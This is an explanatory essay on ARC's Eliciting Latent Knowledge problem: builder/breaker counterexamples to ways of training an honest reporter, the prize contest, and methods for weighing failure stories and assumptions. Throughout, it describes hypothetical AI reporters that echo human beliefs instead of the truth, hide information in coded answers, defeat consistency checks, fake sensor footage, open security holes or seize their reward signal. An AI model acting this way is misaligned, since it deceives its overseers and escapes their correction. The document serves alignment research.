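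**Complexity.** The translator should be simpler than the simulator, because it only has to map each human concept to the way the predictor represents it, while the simulator has to contain a whole model of how people reason. The difference in complexity should be even larger if the developers train a separate reporter for a single question, such as where the diamond is.

However, the simulator's complexity depends only on the human net, while the translator can become more complicated as the predictor grows. A translator can easily count the people in a room if the predictor represents the room as solid bodies. It needs more complicated rules if the predictor represents the room as molecules, and still more complicated ones for atoms or fields.

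The Game of Life example shows how the simulator can be simpler than the translator. If a familiar object consists of $n$ cells, the translator has to store the whole pattern, so its description grows in proportion to $n$. Christiano and colleagues assume that a description of how people expect such objects to behave grows more slowly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the translator needs $n$ units and the simulator needs $5{,}000 + 50\sqrt{n}$. The translator is simpler at 1,000 cells, with 1,000 units against about 6,600, but the simulator is simpler at 100,000 cells, with about 20,800 against 100,000.

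They admit that their physics example isn't realistic, and that nobody could add layers forever because the physical world has only finite complexity. But they still find complicated translation plausible because the inner workings of existing networks are so complex.

**Computation time.** A penalty on computation time might favour the translator, because the simulator has to run inference on the whole human net to answer even one question, while the translator can look up what the predictor has already computed. But if the predictor has $10^{13}$ nodes, the translator may have to read many of them, and this repair seems to fail for the same reason as the penalty on complexity.

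But the simulator reasons as well as it can, and good reasoning can take a lot of computation. The translator can reuse reasoning the predictor has already done, and that advantage may grow with the size of the AI system. So the breaker also has to claim that the training questions never require very hard inference from the simulator. Hard problems do exist, such as recovering a message from its encrypted form, but that one could be too hard for both reporters, so it would not give the translator an advantage.

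Christiano and colleagues say this counterexample leaves the builder much more hope than the earlier ones. They can't rule out a clever set of questions that require a lot of computation from the simulator but little from the translator. They would also accept a partial success, in which the reporter with the lowest loss contains a translator along with some less honest shortcuts. They think the hardest part of the problem might then be over.

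**Reliance on late variables.** The predictor computes its forecast of the video last. The simulator needs that forecast to work out what people will see, while the translator can use earlier results. The builder can exploit this difference by penalizing the reporter for all the computation that went into the values it reads. The penalty also has to cover the reporter's own computation, or the reporter could read only the predictor's inputs and redo everything else without penalty.

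Suppose a thief takes the diamond and leaves a fake screen in front of the camera, and the screen later rips. The translator can report the theft as soon as the predictor has inferred it, but the simulator has to wait until the predictor has worked out whether the camera will show the rip.

The breaker needs a case in which people's beliefs become predictable before the truth does. One such case is a very careful robber who first makes the camera show a safe diamond forever, then steals the real one only if nobody can find out. Once the robber has rigged the camera, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, even though the robber might not take it. A bad reporter can save computation by answering "safe" as soon as it can show that either the diamond will stay or people will think so. If that shortcut ever saves time in training, the developers may end up with a reporter that uses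 it.

**Working with many predictors.** The builder can add a penalty of about $\log K$, where $K$ is the number of predictors with which the reporter gives plausible answers. This penalizes the simulator more than the translator, because the simulator uses only the videos and the actions and so works with any predictor that represents them in the same way. If the translator detects a diamond by checking whether nodes 38 and 187 of the predictor are equal, it will give gibberish answers with a different predictor.

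This has a natural justification, though it may look like a trick. A translator between the two nets also contains a lot of information about the predictor, so the same parameters could help specify both. The predictor and translator together might then need fewer parameters than the predictor and simulator.

The breaker replies with a simulator that has memorised what the predictor should look like. Before each question, it checks one random part of the predictor and answers with nonsense if that part doesn't match, so it works with exactly one predictor. The checks take hardly any time. Memorising the predictor takes few parameters if the predictor has a short description, which is possible even for an enormous net, since a vast number of atoms can obey the same few laws. But a good predictor would also have to represent the starting conditions, including a lot about human psychology, and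 those are not simple. Christiano and colleagues doubt that this complexity saves the repair but say that the question isn't completely settled.

**Inconsistency.** The last repair compares the reporter's answers across many inputs. If two situations are almost identical but one contains obvious tampering, a reporter that mentions tampering only in the obvious case looks suspicious.

Another sign is less visible. Suppose some plans have a harmless-looking feature $X$, such as repeatedly reading the same memory location, that helps to corrupt the camera. For these plans the predictor gives a 49% chance of tampering and a 1% chance that the SmartVault really stops the thief, so it predicts that the video will show a diamond about half the time. People see nothing special in $X$ and would give each event a 1% chance.

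| Chance given $X$ | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Tampering | 49% | 25% |
| SmartVault stops the thief | 1% | 25% |
| Both, as reported | about 0.5% | under 1% |
| Both, if the events were independent | about 0.5% | about 6% |

A person who sees the diamond on the video thinks either event would explain it and that the two are equally likely. The simulator therefore splits the 50% evenly between them and almost never reports both. The two events then seem negatively correlated for no reason, and the developers can penalise the reporter for that.

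To pass such checks, a bad reporter may have to consider a huge number of other inputs, because it has no information about which of its answers the developers will compare. Telling the truth might take the least computation of any way to stay consistent. Christiano and colleagues see an analogy in complexity theory, where a weak verifier can check many more claims by questioning two provers who cannot communicate than by questioning one.

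A bad reporter might still learn to look consistent. It could start from the simulator's answers, search for correlations that would expose it, and adjust its answers to counteract those correlations. This requires information about where people's expectations are wrong, but the reporter may not need the full predictor to get it. If the human net has size $N$ and the predictor has size $10^{12}N$, a model of size $2N$ might reveal enough human errors. Running that model 1,000 times would take about $2{,}000N$ compute, or two billionths of the compute needed to go through the whole predictor once.

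They suspect that some way of cheating always exists, because otherwise the consistency checks alone would be enough to determine the truth. But they call their argument "very far from watertight" and think it quite possible that some check would give the translator a large advantage.

### The common pattern

| Repair | What defeats it | Stated confidence in the counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| Labels from the operator | Better reasoning with the same human concepts | No serious doubt |
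| AI help for people | Science may cost more than gradient descent | Plausible on the surface |
| Imitative generalization | The best model may drop human concepts | Plausible, but so is the opposite |
| Penalty on complexity | Translation may be more complex than a model of people | Plausible, though the example is unrealistic |
| Penalty on computation time | Human inference may be cheap enough | Leaves much more hope |
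| Penalty on late variables | People's beliefs may be predictable before the truth | No serious doubt |
| Penalty on working with many predictors | The reporter can memorise a check | Not completely settled |
| Penalty on inconsistency | The reporter can learn to look consistent | Very far from watertight |

The changes to the data share a weakness. Let $F$ be the process that produces the feedback. At first $F$ is a person watching a video, then an operator, then a team with AI assistants. A reporter that reproduces $F$ has a perfect score by definition, while the translator has a perfect score only where $F$ gives the right answer. So any feedback that fits the intended behaviour also fits a model of the feedback process. Better feedback forces the bad reporter to model a more sophisticated process, but such a reporter is still possible. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful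 AI* says more simply that if the answers in the training data are all correct, the AI has no reason to prefer the truth to what the questioner thinks is true.

On this basis, ARC recommends a general strategy for breakers, which it calls "get what you train for". If a builder trains a model to minimise a loss, the breaker should look for a case where the model deliberately chooses its answers to minimise that loss. ARC also suspects that better data alone can't solve ELK, and that the loss needs to depend on the model's internal structure as well as its answers.

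The pattern is weaker against penalties because it shows only that a bad reporter with a perfect score exists, not that this reporter is simpler or faster than the translator. To beat a penalty, the breaker has to add assumptions about the sizes of the two nets or the difficulty of human inference, which the builder can dispute. This is why most of the stated doubts concern penalties.

It also changed how Christiano and colleagues saw the problem. They had first thought the hard part was finding any loss that was lower for the translator than for the simulator. By the end, several of their techniques seemed able to handle the simplest version of the counterexample, and they no longer knew whether there was a fundamental difficulty or just a series of technical ones. If there was a fundamental difficulty, they thought nobody had yet found a counterexample that captured it cleanly. Christiano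 gave a 25% chance that progress within a year would greatly change the picture.

### How a breaker aims at a whole family

Most of the eight counterexamples apply to far more than one strategy, because the breaker tries to defeat every strategy that could be built on the same loose idea, such as using AI to improve human understanding.

An argument can cover a whole family of proposals by granting the builder the best case. The argument about the resources science requires assumes that the assistants are as honest and helpful as possible and that every other problem with training them can be solved. It therefore applies to debate, iterated amplification and similar methods, and making the assistants more honest won't defeat it. Similarly, the counterexample to complexity penalties doesn't depend on whether developers stop training early or keep the network's parameters small.

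Such arguments leave a lot unspecified. Christiano and colleagues compare this to a mathematician writing an informal proof that they expect they could formalise if necessary. If someone asks for a precise version and the breaker can't produce one, that is a sign that the breaker relied too much on intuition.

### Repairs from outside

Other researchers soon proposed repairs, some of which used extra sensors or experiments. Christiano answered these in the Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals*. One idea was to install sensors that the predictor isn't trained to forecast and show their readings to the people who label the data. But the simulator can predict those readings too, and answer as a person who had seen everything would.

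Another idea was to look for a short series of actions that would reveal existing tampering. Christiano imagines an AI system that spends $10N + 100$ steps tampering with the sensors, after which undoing the work and showing that something is wrong takes $N$ steps. A simple 200-step attempt takes 10 steps to undo, but a 3,100-step attempt takes 300. A 300-step series that reveals tampering is no evidence that the tampering happened earlier, because the AI system could have tampered from scratch in 200 steps. The states with the most tampering could therefore look the safest, because they take the most steps to expose.

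As in his earlier failure stories, he claims only that these failures are possible.

ARC then opened the game to everyone, with prizes of $5,000 to $50,000 for proposals submitted before 15 February 2022. An entry had to work in a world with all the awkward features that ARC had listed so far, or show that some of them were impossible or contradicted each other, but it didn't have to solve ELK. The list included a predictor that is arbitrarily large but has a short description, easy inference in the human net, and tampering that no later action can reveal.

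Any entry that would force the breaker to assume something new about the world qualified for $5,000. The top prize was for a proposal that ARC had not considered and that either seemed promising enough or took a new idea to break. If several people sent in similar ideas, ARC might publish a counterexample, which later entries would also have to survive. According to *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the contest was mostly a way to find potential recruits for ARC, which had two researchers at the time.

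The Alignment Research Center's *ELK First Round Contest Winners* reports that the first round brought 30 proposals from 25 people, and that eight of them shared $70,000. The center's *ELK prize results*, published in March 2022, reports that 32 of the final 197 proposals won prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 received honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. None won the full $50,000. The number and quality of the entries surprised the judges, but most entries explored approaches the judges had already considered. The judges also admitted that they had made many difficult judgement calls and applied slightly different standards in the two halves of the contest.

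### Entries that fell to known counterexamples

One group of proposals rewarded reporters whose answers vary with what is really happening. If two situations produce the same video but the diamond is safe in only one, the translator gives different answers, while the simulator gives the same answer. But a bad reporter can vary its answers more easily by using the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers to pick among the stories a person would find consistent with the video. ARC had already listed this counterexample, so the best of these proposals received only honourable mentions.

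A more popular idea was to reward the reporter for answers that help a second AI system with some task, such as guessing the predictor's internal state. Random answers would be little help. But the reporter could hide information in its choice of words, or in arbitrary answers to questions where people are unsure, and the second system could learn the code. The Alignment Research Center thought a reporter could nearly always find some way to hide information like this, and it gave honourable mentions to proposals that this counterexample could defeat.

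Other entrants blocked the simple codes by allowing only short answers and requiring all the answers to be consistent with each other. The breaker then had to assume that the reporter could encode information in details that the video does not determine, such as, in an extreme case, events on the dark side of the moon. The judges counted this as a substantial new assumption about the world, so these proposals won prizes.

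### Entries that needed a new one

One prizewinner suggested that small changes in the world should cause only small changes in the reporter's answers. Suppose a thief repeatedly raises a fake screen in front of the camera, taking one second the first time, half a second the next, and so on. Once the screen goes up between two frames of the video, the simulator's answer changes from "stolen" to "safe", although that attempt is almost the same as the one before. To use this idea, developers have to measure how similar two situations are, and the obvious way is to compare the predictor's internal states. The breaker supposes that the predictor describes the world in sentences. Inserting the word "not" barely changes a sentence but can reverse its meaning, so the translator's answers would also change abruptly.

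Demski won a prize for a test that alters the predictor. The developers look for the smallest change to the predictor's internal state that makes the reporter change one answer. They then rerun the later part of the computation and ask people whether the reporter's other answers still make sense.

The counterexample is a reporter that checks one fixed spot in the predictor. While the spot looks normal, the reporter simulates people as before. If someone alters the spot, the reporter interprets the alteration as a coded description of an imaginary situation and answers as a person would in that situation. Altering the spot is a very small change, so the test selects it, and all the answers are consistent with each other.

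Several winners proposed training a series of reporters alongside gradually more powerful predictors. Translation may be the simplest option for a weak predictor, and each later reporter would then need only a small update. Many machine learning researchers similarly hope that a system that is honest early in training will stay honest because dishonesty would take a bigger change. The breaker supposes that at some point the predictor begins to model the world in a second, quite different way. In the Game of Life, it might start to track moving objects as well as individual cells.

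The predictor can introduce the new method gradually, but the translator needs a complete new set of translation rules for it at once, and adding a human simulator for that part may be simpler. The reporter would then probably translate the predictor's knowledge accurately where it is stored using the old method, but repeat human beliefs where it is stored using the new one.

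## Deciding whether a failure story counts

The breaker wins a round by telling a plausible story, so the players need to agree on what is plausible. Nobody has written down an exact rule. In *My research methodology*, Christiano says it is unclear what makes a failure story plausible, or which facts about the world an algorithm may rely on, and he counts this as a big reason to be more sceptical about alignment than about other theoretical problems. The reader who proposed the five-level scale pressed him on the same point, arguing that the method turns into ordinary paranoia if the standards of plausibility are loose and into typical-case alignment if they are strict.

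### How convincing a story has to be

Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, supported the method but asked Christiano how he could tell that a failure story was convincing enough to go back to looking for algorithms. Shah was thinking of iterated amplification, for which people had raised hard cases early on, such as translating between two languages with the help of people who know only one of them. Christiano's later argument against the approach seemed to Shah to be a clearer, more general version of the same objection, so he wanted to know what had changed.

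Christiano replied that he treats a story as plausible until somebody proves it implausible, which he called a pretty low bar. He doubted that he had ever been unable to tell a story about how iterated amplification might fail. But until mid-2017 he had thought that something like it might work without too many big changes, and he saw no clean line between changing an algorithm a lot and replacing it. So he had changed his estimate of how much repair the algorithm needed, not his standard for failure stories. A counterexample shows that the present version fails, but the builder still has to judge whether to repair it or replace it.

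A bar this low might seem to admit a story that defeats every proposal. In Shah's example, the developers overlook some circumstance, the model learns a rule of thumb that works in every circumstance they did consider, and the rule fails when the overlooked circumstance arises. Nobody could rule this out for any proposal.

Christiano accepted such a story only as a starting point. He wanted to know what the rule of thumb was and why it would lead the model to do something catastrophic in that circumstance. He considers a story plausible if there is some plausible way to fill in all its details. He can't specify a billion parameters one by one, so he adds detail a limited number of times and accepts the story if no contradiction has appeared. Shah answered that this took a good deal of intuition and that he didn't think he could apply the method himself. Two careful breakers could stop adding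 detail at different points, but the test still excludes a story that nobody can make more specific.

Accepting a failure story doesn't mean predicting it. In *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*, Demski illustrates this with wireheading, in which an AI system trained by rewards seizes control of the reward signal instead of doing its task. Demski thinks alignment researchers are claiming only that rewards alone can't rule this out, though someone who reads the literature could easily conclude that they confidently expect it. If a builder proposed a plan that relied on systems wireheading, the breaker would instead ask what happens if they don't. The two stories contradict each other, but each is a fair objection to a plan that depends on the other.

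### What the builder can answer

The builder usually starts by asking for more detail. For example, if the breaker says that a system trained on human ratings fakes its own camera footage, the builder might ask how it fools the raters. The breaker might answer that it changes some configuration files in a way that opens a security hole people can't recognise, then sends an innocent-looking email that enlists an outside attacker. The builder might then ask why that would earn a higher rating. The breaker might answer that the developers are training the system to design a computing cluster, and it corrupts the benchmarks they use to measure the cluster's performance. The breaker doesn't claim that events would go exactly like this, but each added detail gives both players another chance to notice that the story makes no sense or implies something strange about the world.

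A builder can also complain that the test case is too simple. Christiano and colleagues model human learning as replacing one Bayes net with another, and admit that real learning is much more complex. The builder may name an important property of human learning that this model leaves out, and demand a test case that includes it.

Once the story has enough detail, the builder can look for a contradiction. In the counterexample about the cost of science, for instance, the breaker could answer "no" every time the builder asks whether people could learn a particular fact by a particular method. The builder would win by showing that these answers can't all be true.

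If the story is consistent, the builder can still argue that training would lead to the intended behaviour. Christiano tries this on his own stories. A story usually claims that training produces a particular bad model, so he looks for a different model that performs better on the training data, or that training would find more easily. Demski says that if the breaker's case exposes a testable assumption, the builder's next move may be to test it.

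The remaining answer is to admit that the story could happen and exclude it with an explicit assumption. Unlike the other answers, this one limits the builder's promise of safety to cases where the assumption is true.

Demski considers a fiddly technical objection to an informal plan a good sign, because a breaker who thought the whole plan was doomed should have produced a story that showed why. He allows that some breakers may feel a plan is hopeless but find only small flaws in it. They can still make slow progress by ruling out one specific version after another.

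### A physics story, withdrawn and restored

Christiano applied most of these steps to his own failure story about imitative generalization. This method scores each change $z$ to the human picture of the world by how well it helps people predict and how likely it seems to them.

In the story, the AI system learns to predict the world, including human behaviour, by simulating atoms. It also finds an easy way to read its data off the simulation, perhaps by looking up the bits stored in a simulated computer. It therefore never needs to learn which atoms make up a person or a diamond.

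Let $z_1$ be a change that contains only the facts about atoms and the trick for reading off the data. Let $z_2$ contain all of that plus an account of how atoms make up the things people care about. People predict the video equally well with either, so the scores differ only in how likely the two changes seem to people:

$$\text{score}(z_2) - \text{score}(z_1) = \log P_H(z_2) - \log P_H(z_1) \le 0$$

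The difference can't be positive, because $z_2$ makes every claim that $z_1$ makes and some others. If people thought the extra claims had a one in 1,000 chance of being right, given the rest, $z_2$ would score about 6.9 lower (using natural logarithms). The search would select $z_1$ and discard the part that people need to ask about the diamond.

Christiano found that the story was impossible. The system reads its data off a simulated computer, so the simulation has to include the computer that runs it. No computer can simulate itself in full detail, because a machine made of $N$ atoms would have to track all $N$ of them and their surroundings, and also work out what they do next.

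The contradiction removed only a detail that the breaker could do without. An AI system has to reason about some parts of the world in a rough, high-level way, but its model could still be lower-level than anything people are used to. More realistically, its model could be simpler than the human one but alien to people, who would then have the same difficulty. The inequality above depends only on the extra claims adding nothing to the predictions, not on the model describing atoms. A builder who finds a contradiction should therefore check whether the story still works once the breaker drops the part that caused it.

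The weaker story is harder to refute, partly because it is less definite. Nobody can say what an alien model would look like, whereas a simulation of atoms is easy to picture. Christiano allowed that further work might reveal other contradictions, but he had thought about the story enough to believe it could probably happen, so he went back to improving or replacing the algorithm. The ontology mismatch in ARC's report later raised much the same difficulty.

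He included the story partly to show how far he is willing to stretch the word "plausible". Completely concrete and realistic stories are extremely hard to tell, so he expects stories to feel stranger as they become more concrete. He accepts this unless a story contradicts a clear assumption about reality that alignment might rely on. If it does, he wants researchers to state the assumption and explain why the unrealistic part of the story excuses the failure.

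### Turning a story into an assumption

Suppose a builder has a training strategy that produces a well-behaved AI system, and the breaker tells a story in which a rival runs an unaligned system that gathers money and power by methods the well-behaved one can't match, and ends up controlling the future. The builder's training strategy worked, so changing it can't prevent this outcome.

Christiano's own example of an assumption that excludes stories comes from *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). The assumption is that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a group of people of similar size has an analogous strategy that would gain them a similar amount of flexible influence, meaning resources and power they can later use for whatever they turn out to want. The name comes from a proof about certain games in which an extra move never hurts a player.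 The second player can't have a winning strategy in these games, because the first player could make any move and then copy that strategy, and both players can't win.

Once the builder makes this assumption, the breaker can no longer use the story about the rival, because the people with the well-behaved system could have done something equivalent. The builder's conclusion now depends on the assumption, and anyone who doubts the assumption can still use the rival story as a counterexample.

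Wei Dai, a cryptography engineer who writes about alignment, asked in the comments in what sense this was an assumption, since people seemed to be treating it as something researchers should try to make true. Christiano said he had meant a premise he could use to argue that an alignment scheme would lead to an acceptable outcome. He agreed that the research goal needed a better name.

Dai also noticed that people, himself included, were switching between two versions of the assumption. In the narrow version, people can gain a similar amount of influence. The builder's conclusion requires the stronger version, which adds that this influence would be enough to get them an acceptable outcome.

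A small game shows how far apart they can be. Players A and B value the possible results as follows:

| Result | Value to A | Value to B |
|---|---|---|
| A wins | 3 | 0 |
| B wins | 2 | 3 |
| Both lose | 0 | 0 |

A moves first and may surrender, pass, or press a button that gives A a 60% chance of winning and a 40% chance that both lose. If A passes, B has the same choices, but the button now gives B the 60% chance of winning. If both pass, each has an even chance of winning. On B's turn, pressing is worth $0.6 \times 3 = 1.8$ to B and passing only 1.5, so B would press. A can work this out in advance, so passing is worth $0.6 \times 2 = 1.2$ to A, while pressing is worth 1.8 and surrendering is worth 2.

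So A surrenders, even though A has the same button and moves first. A could copy B's strategy and get the same 60% chance of winning, which is all the narrow version guarantees. But A minds if both players lose, while B cares only about winning, so copying B is worse for A than surrendering. The proof about games doesn't apply here because one player's loss isn't always the other's gain.

Dai had another objection to treating the assumption as a default. People make mistakes that an ideal strategist wouldn't, and an AI system that respects their wishes may have to respect their mistakes too. People may also fail to understand a subtle strategy well enough to copy it. Christiano himself added that the assumption could fail if people handed their resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith later argued that good values might lose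 a long competition to "locust-like" values of growth and power for their own sake, even if researchers have solved the technical problem of alignment.

These objections are also counterexamples, but the breaker has aimed them at the assumption instead of the training strategy. Excluding a story therefore shifts the dispute to the assumption. This is still worthwhile if the assumption is easier to examine than the story was, or if many proposals need the same assumption, because researchers can then examine it once for all of them.

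### Redefining terms and adding conditions

Mathematicians also have to decide what to do when a counterexample threatens a claim they believe. The philosopher of mathematics Imre Lakatos (1963), in *Proofs and Refutations (I)*, sorted their responses by following an imaginary class through an argument about polyhedra, which are solids with flat faces. The class believes that the numbers of vertices, edges and faces always satisfy

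$$V - E + F = 2$$

A cube fits, since its vertices minus its edges plus its faces is $8 - 12 + 6 = 2$. But a picture frame made of four bars that meet at the corners, each with four flat faces, has 16 vertices, 32 edges and 16 faces, and $16 - 32 + 16 = 0$.

The class could surrender and drop the claim, or it could declare that a picture frame isn't a polyhedron, which Lakatos calls monster-barring. As *A Formal Approach to Lakatosian Heuristics* (2012) explains, monsters are objects that nobody had in mind when making the conjecture, so its defenders exclude them. In exception-barring, the class admits that the frame is a polyhedron and restricts the claim, either by listing exceptions or by limiting it to solids that seem safe, such as those without holes or dents.

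Lakatos also describes lemma-incorporation, in which the class finds the step in its proof that fails for the counterexample. The proof starts by removing one face and stretching the rest of the surface flat. This works for a cube but not for a picture frame, because of the hole. The class then restricts the theorem to solids whose surface can be stretched flat in this way.

The students also coin the word "Eulerian" for polyhedra that satisfy the formula. According to *Lakatos as Dialectical Realist* (2009), the word picked out a useful category, the polyhedra that can be deformed into a sphere. A definition that people invent to save a claim may thus turn out to be useful, but the students had to learn what the Eulerian polyhedra had in common before the word was informative.

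A builder can also bar monsters, by defining a counterexample away. The builder might say that the human simulator hasn't really learned the task, and that the proposal only guaranteed honesty from reporters that have. That makes the guarantee true by definition, but it is worthless in practice because developers can't tell from the answers which kind of reporter they have. It therefore fails Demski's requirement that the conclusion guarantee something worth having.

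ARC's exclusion of the reporter that says "banana" in 2022 resembles monster-barring but is closer to lemma-incorporation, because the reason Christiano and colleagues give for it covers every needlessly odd solution, not just this one. Nobody has stated exactly which solutions count as odd, though. A builder could do the same for imitative generalization by adding the condition that the best-scoring model keeps the things people want to ask about. Researchers could then study when that condition holds.

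The comparison is limited because a theorem about sphere-like solids stays true and useful however many picture frames there are, but a builder who adds a condition still needs real AI systems to meet it. The developers may have little control over whether they do.

### Weighing a story by its probability

Under ARC's standard, the builder can't dismiss a consistent failure story as unlikely. Demski's looser rules allow this, so the players also have to judge how likely each counterexample is.

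Demski's illustration in the discussion under *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion* uses coins. The builder says that at least one of several tossed coins will land heads, and the breaker replies that they might all land tails. If the coins are fair and the tosses independent, the chance of this is

$$P(\text{all } n \text{ coins land tails}) = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^n$$

With ten coins, the chance is one in 1,024, or about 0.1%, which Demski says may be common enough to defeat the proposal. With a billion coins, the chance is about one in $10^{301{,}000{,}000}$, and the players can ignore it. Worst-case rules treat the two cases alike because the breaker's story is consistent in both.

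How unlikely a failure story must be before it can be dismissed depends on the stakes. Sometimes people should just choose the plan that looks best. Demski puts AI safety among the problems that need great rigour, because a failure could be so extreme that humanity gets only one attempt. Even a 0.1% chance of such a failure might be too high, though the same chance of losing a bet on coins would hardly matter.

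The builder's tiny number for a billion coins also depends on the assumption that the coins are fair and independent. Suppose there is a chance $\varepsilon$ that they all came from a faulty batch with tails on both sides. Then

$$P(\text{all tails}) = \varepsilon + (1 - \varepsilon)\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^n$$

If $\varepsilon$ is one in 10,000, the chance for a billion coins is also about one in 10,000, and adding more coins won't lower it. Almost all the remaining risk comes from the assumption, so a breaker who understands this will ask where the coins came from instead of discussing unlucky tosses.

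Demski warns that players shouldn't weigh a story only by its own probability. One counterexample may make it obvious that the breaker could think of many others like it, and together they may be too probable to dismiss. Suppose a story has a one in 10,000 chance of coming true, and there are 2,000 similar but independent stories. The chance that at least one comes true is

$$1 - \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{10{,}000}\right)^{2{,}000} \approx 18\%$$

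The builder would have been wrong to feel safe just because each story was far-fetched. A builder could have answered the stories together by finding an unlikely condition that all of them required. If all 2,000 required the predictor to use one particular kind of reasoning, and there was only a 1% chance that it did, then the chance of any of them happening couldn't exceed 1%. Breakers add detail to make a story easier to check, but that detail also makes the story less likely to come true exactly as told. The probability of one specific story is therefore a poor guide to how likely that type of failure is.

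The estimates are less reassuring when an AI system searches for plans, because it doesn't choose among them at random. Suppose each plan has an independent 1 in 1,024 chance of producing a fake video that looks better than any honest one. A system that picked a plan at random would almost always be harmless. But if it compared 10,000 plans and chose the one with the best-looking video, there would be a more than 99.99% chance that at least one video was such a fake, in which case the system would choose a fake.

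## Scoring the same proposals by their assumptions

ARC's worst-case standard gives every broken proposal the same verdict, so it doesn't help someone choose between them. An assumption count can always produce a ranking, but for the SmartVault, a plain count ranks the proposals in the reverse of the order the counterexamples suggest.

### Three lists for the SmartVault

Consider the builder's original strategy, which trains the reporter on easy questions, and two of its repairs. In one, an operator tries to fool the observers and then labels what really happened. In the other, AI assistants first teach the operator new science. Going by the descriptions that Christiano and colleagues give, a careful author might write down these assumptions:

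| Assumption | Easy questions | Operator labels | AI help |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The predictor has worked out what happens to the diamond, and the reporter can read it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2. Whoever labels the training cases labels them correctly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 3. Training produces a reporter that matches the labels | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 4. The reporter answers hard questions by the method it learned in training | Yes | Yes | Yes |
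| 5. The operator can carry out tampering that observers would miss | | Yes | Yes |
| 6. Any reporter that would hide tampering gets some training cases wrong | | Yes | Yes |
| 7. The AI assistants honestly describe what they find | | | Yes |
| 8. The assistants can teach people whatever the predictor knows, at little extra cost | | | Yes |
| **Total** | 4 | 6 | 8 |

The easy questions proposal has the fewest assumptions, so it ranks first on a plain count. It also ranks first on a weighted count if each assumption independently has a 95% chance of being true. The chance that all of a proposal's assumptions are true is then about 81% for easy questions, 74% for operator labels and 66% for AI help.

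But the first list does not rule out the human simulator. Suppose the predictor has tracked the diamond perfectly, the labels contain no mistakes, training fits them exactly, and the reporter treats hard questions just as it treated easy ones. The reporter could still be a human simulator, which answered the easy questions by working out what a person would believe and continues to do so when that belief is false.

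Both reporters apply their methods consistently, so assumption 4 doesn't distinguish between them, even though it seems to be the right place for any worry about hard questions. The argument needs training to select the translator over the simulator, but the list omits this premise. An author can easily add it once somebody has described the simulator. Before that, "the reporter learns to answer questions" seems to describe only one possibility, so there is no choice to make an assumption about.

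Adding the premise brings the first list to five assumptions, and it is still the shortest. In the two repairs, assumption 6 already addresses the same issue, because their author knew about the simulator and had to explain how the labels would exclude it. The lists therefore differ in length partly because some proposals have been examined more thoroughly, and counting assumptions penalises those proposals.

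The counterexamples rank the proposals differently. The next table shows which bad reporters match all the training labels under each proposal.

| Bad reporter | Easy questions | Operator labels | AI help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers as an ordinary observer would | Matches | Makes errors | Makes errors |
| Reasons as well as it can with existing human concepts | Matches | Matches | Makes errors |
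| Reasons as well as it can with everything people could learn within the budget | Matches | Matches | Matches |

Operator labels exclude one bad reporter that easy questions let through, and AI help excludes that reporter and a second one. Each repair defeats the previous counterexample but makes the list longer. Ranking the proposals this way requires no probabilities, because AI help excludes every bad reporter that the other two exclude. ARC still rejects all three, because one bad reporter that matches the labels is enough to reject a proposal.

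A plain count also depends on how the author divides the list. An author could combine assumptions 7 and 8 into one assumption about assistants honestly and efficiently teaching people everything, or split them into five. The chance that they all hold is the same either way, so a weighted tally can avoid this problem.

### What the search adds to the lists

The words "at little extra cost" in assumption 8 also came from a counterexample. An author who asked only whether assistants could explain the predictor's knowledge would probably have left those words out, and the shorter assumption might well be true with unlimited computation.

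Lists of assumptions can also hide a flaw that several proposals share, because each author describes it in different words. In a proposal based on rewards, the assumption might be that the system won't seize control of its reward signal. For a reporter, the corresponding assumption is that it won't copy the beliefs of the people who label its answers. In *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*, Demski treats both failures as one counterexample, in which a model learns to predict the feedback process and then aims for good feedback. He concludes that any robust plan has to rule this out with confidence.

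Demski discusses one attempt to fix this flaw. A system that learns only from rewards in its current situation can never learn for certain that corrupting the reward signal is bad, because the corrupted signal would indicate that everything was fine. Everitt and colleagues proposed letting people give feedback on situations that the system isn't in. People could then describe a situation in which the system had manipulated its feedback, and give that situation a low score.

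Demski thinks this makes significant headway. On a list of assumptions, the one about the reward signal would now look much safer. But the system might try to manipulate the people who judge it from that other situation, which could be just as bad. The repair has moved the feedback process to that situation, and a breaker who knows the general flaw will look for it there.

The two methods can also lead researchers to work on different things. Someone reading the AI-help list would probably start with assumption 7, the honesty of the assistants. Christiano and colleagues say the obvious concern is that the assistants will themselves be misaligned, and they add that there may be no viable way to train them safely.

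But that assumption already holds in their counterexample about how much effort science takes. Christiano had spent some time exploring the obstacles to debate and iterated amplification, and he considered the most severe to be those that remain even if the assistants work as intended. The counterexample instead points researchers to assumption 8, where they need a way to give people knowledge roughly as efficiently as gradient descent gives it to a network. Imitative generalization was an attempt to find one.

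### Demski's safety margin

One cause can make several assumptions false. Suppose the assistants run out of computation before they can teach people about some property of transistors. Assumption 8 is then false. Assumption 6 is probably false too, because no training case involves an attack that uses this property, so a reporter that would hide such an attack can still match every label.

If a proposal needs both assumptions, this link makes a weighted tally too pessimistic. Two independent assumptions that each have a 95% chance of being true have about a 90% chance of both being true, but if they are always either both true or both false, that chance is 95%. The link is dangerous when a plan relies on one assumption being true if the other is false.

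In a footnote to *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*, Demski suggests measuring this kind of cover with a safety margin, the number of confident assumptions that can fail without compromising the argument. His example has three assumptions and three arguments for safety, each of which needs a different two:

$$A \land B \rightarrow S \qquad A \land C \rightarrow S \qquad B \land C \rightarrow S$$

If any one assumption is false, one argument still holds, so the margin is one. A plan with a single argument that needs all its assumptions has a margin of zero.

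The SmartVault's owner could get a margin of one by checking the diamond in three ways: asking the reporter, reading a scale under the pedestal and sending a guard to look. The owner then believes whatever at least two of the checks indicate. Assumption $A$ is that the reporter answers correctly, $B$ that the scale reads correctly, and $C$ that the guard reports correctly. If any two of these are true, the owner reaches the right conclusion even if the third check is wrong.

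If each assumption has an independent probability $p$ of being true, the chance that at least two are true is

$$3p^2(1-p) + p^3 = 3p^2 - 2p^3$$

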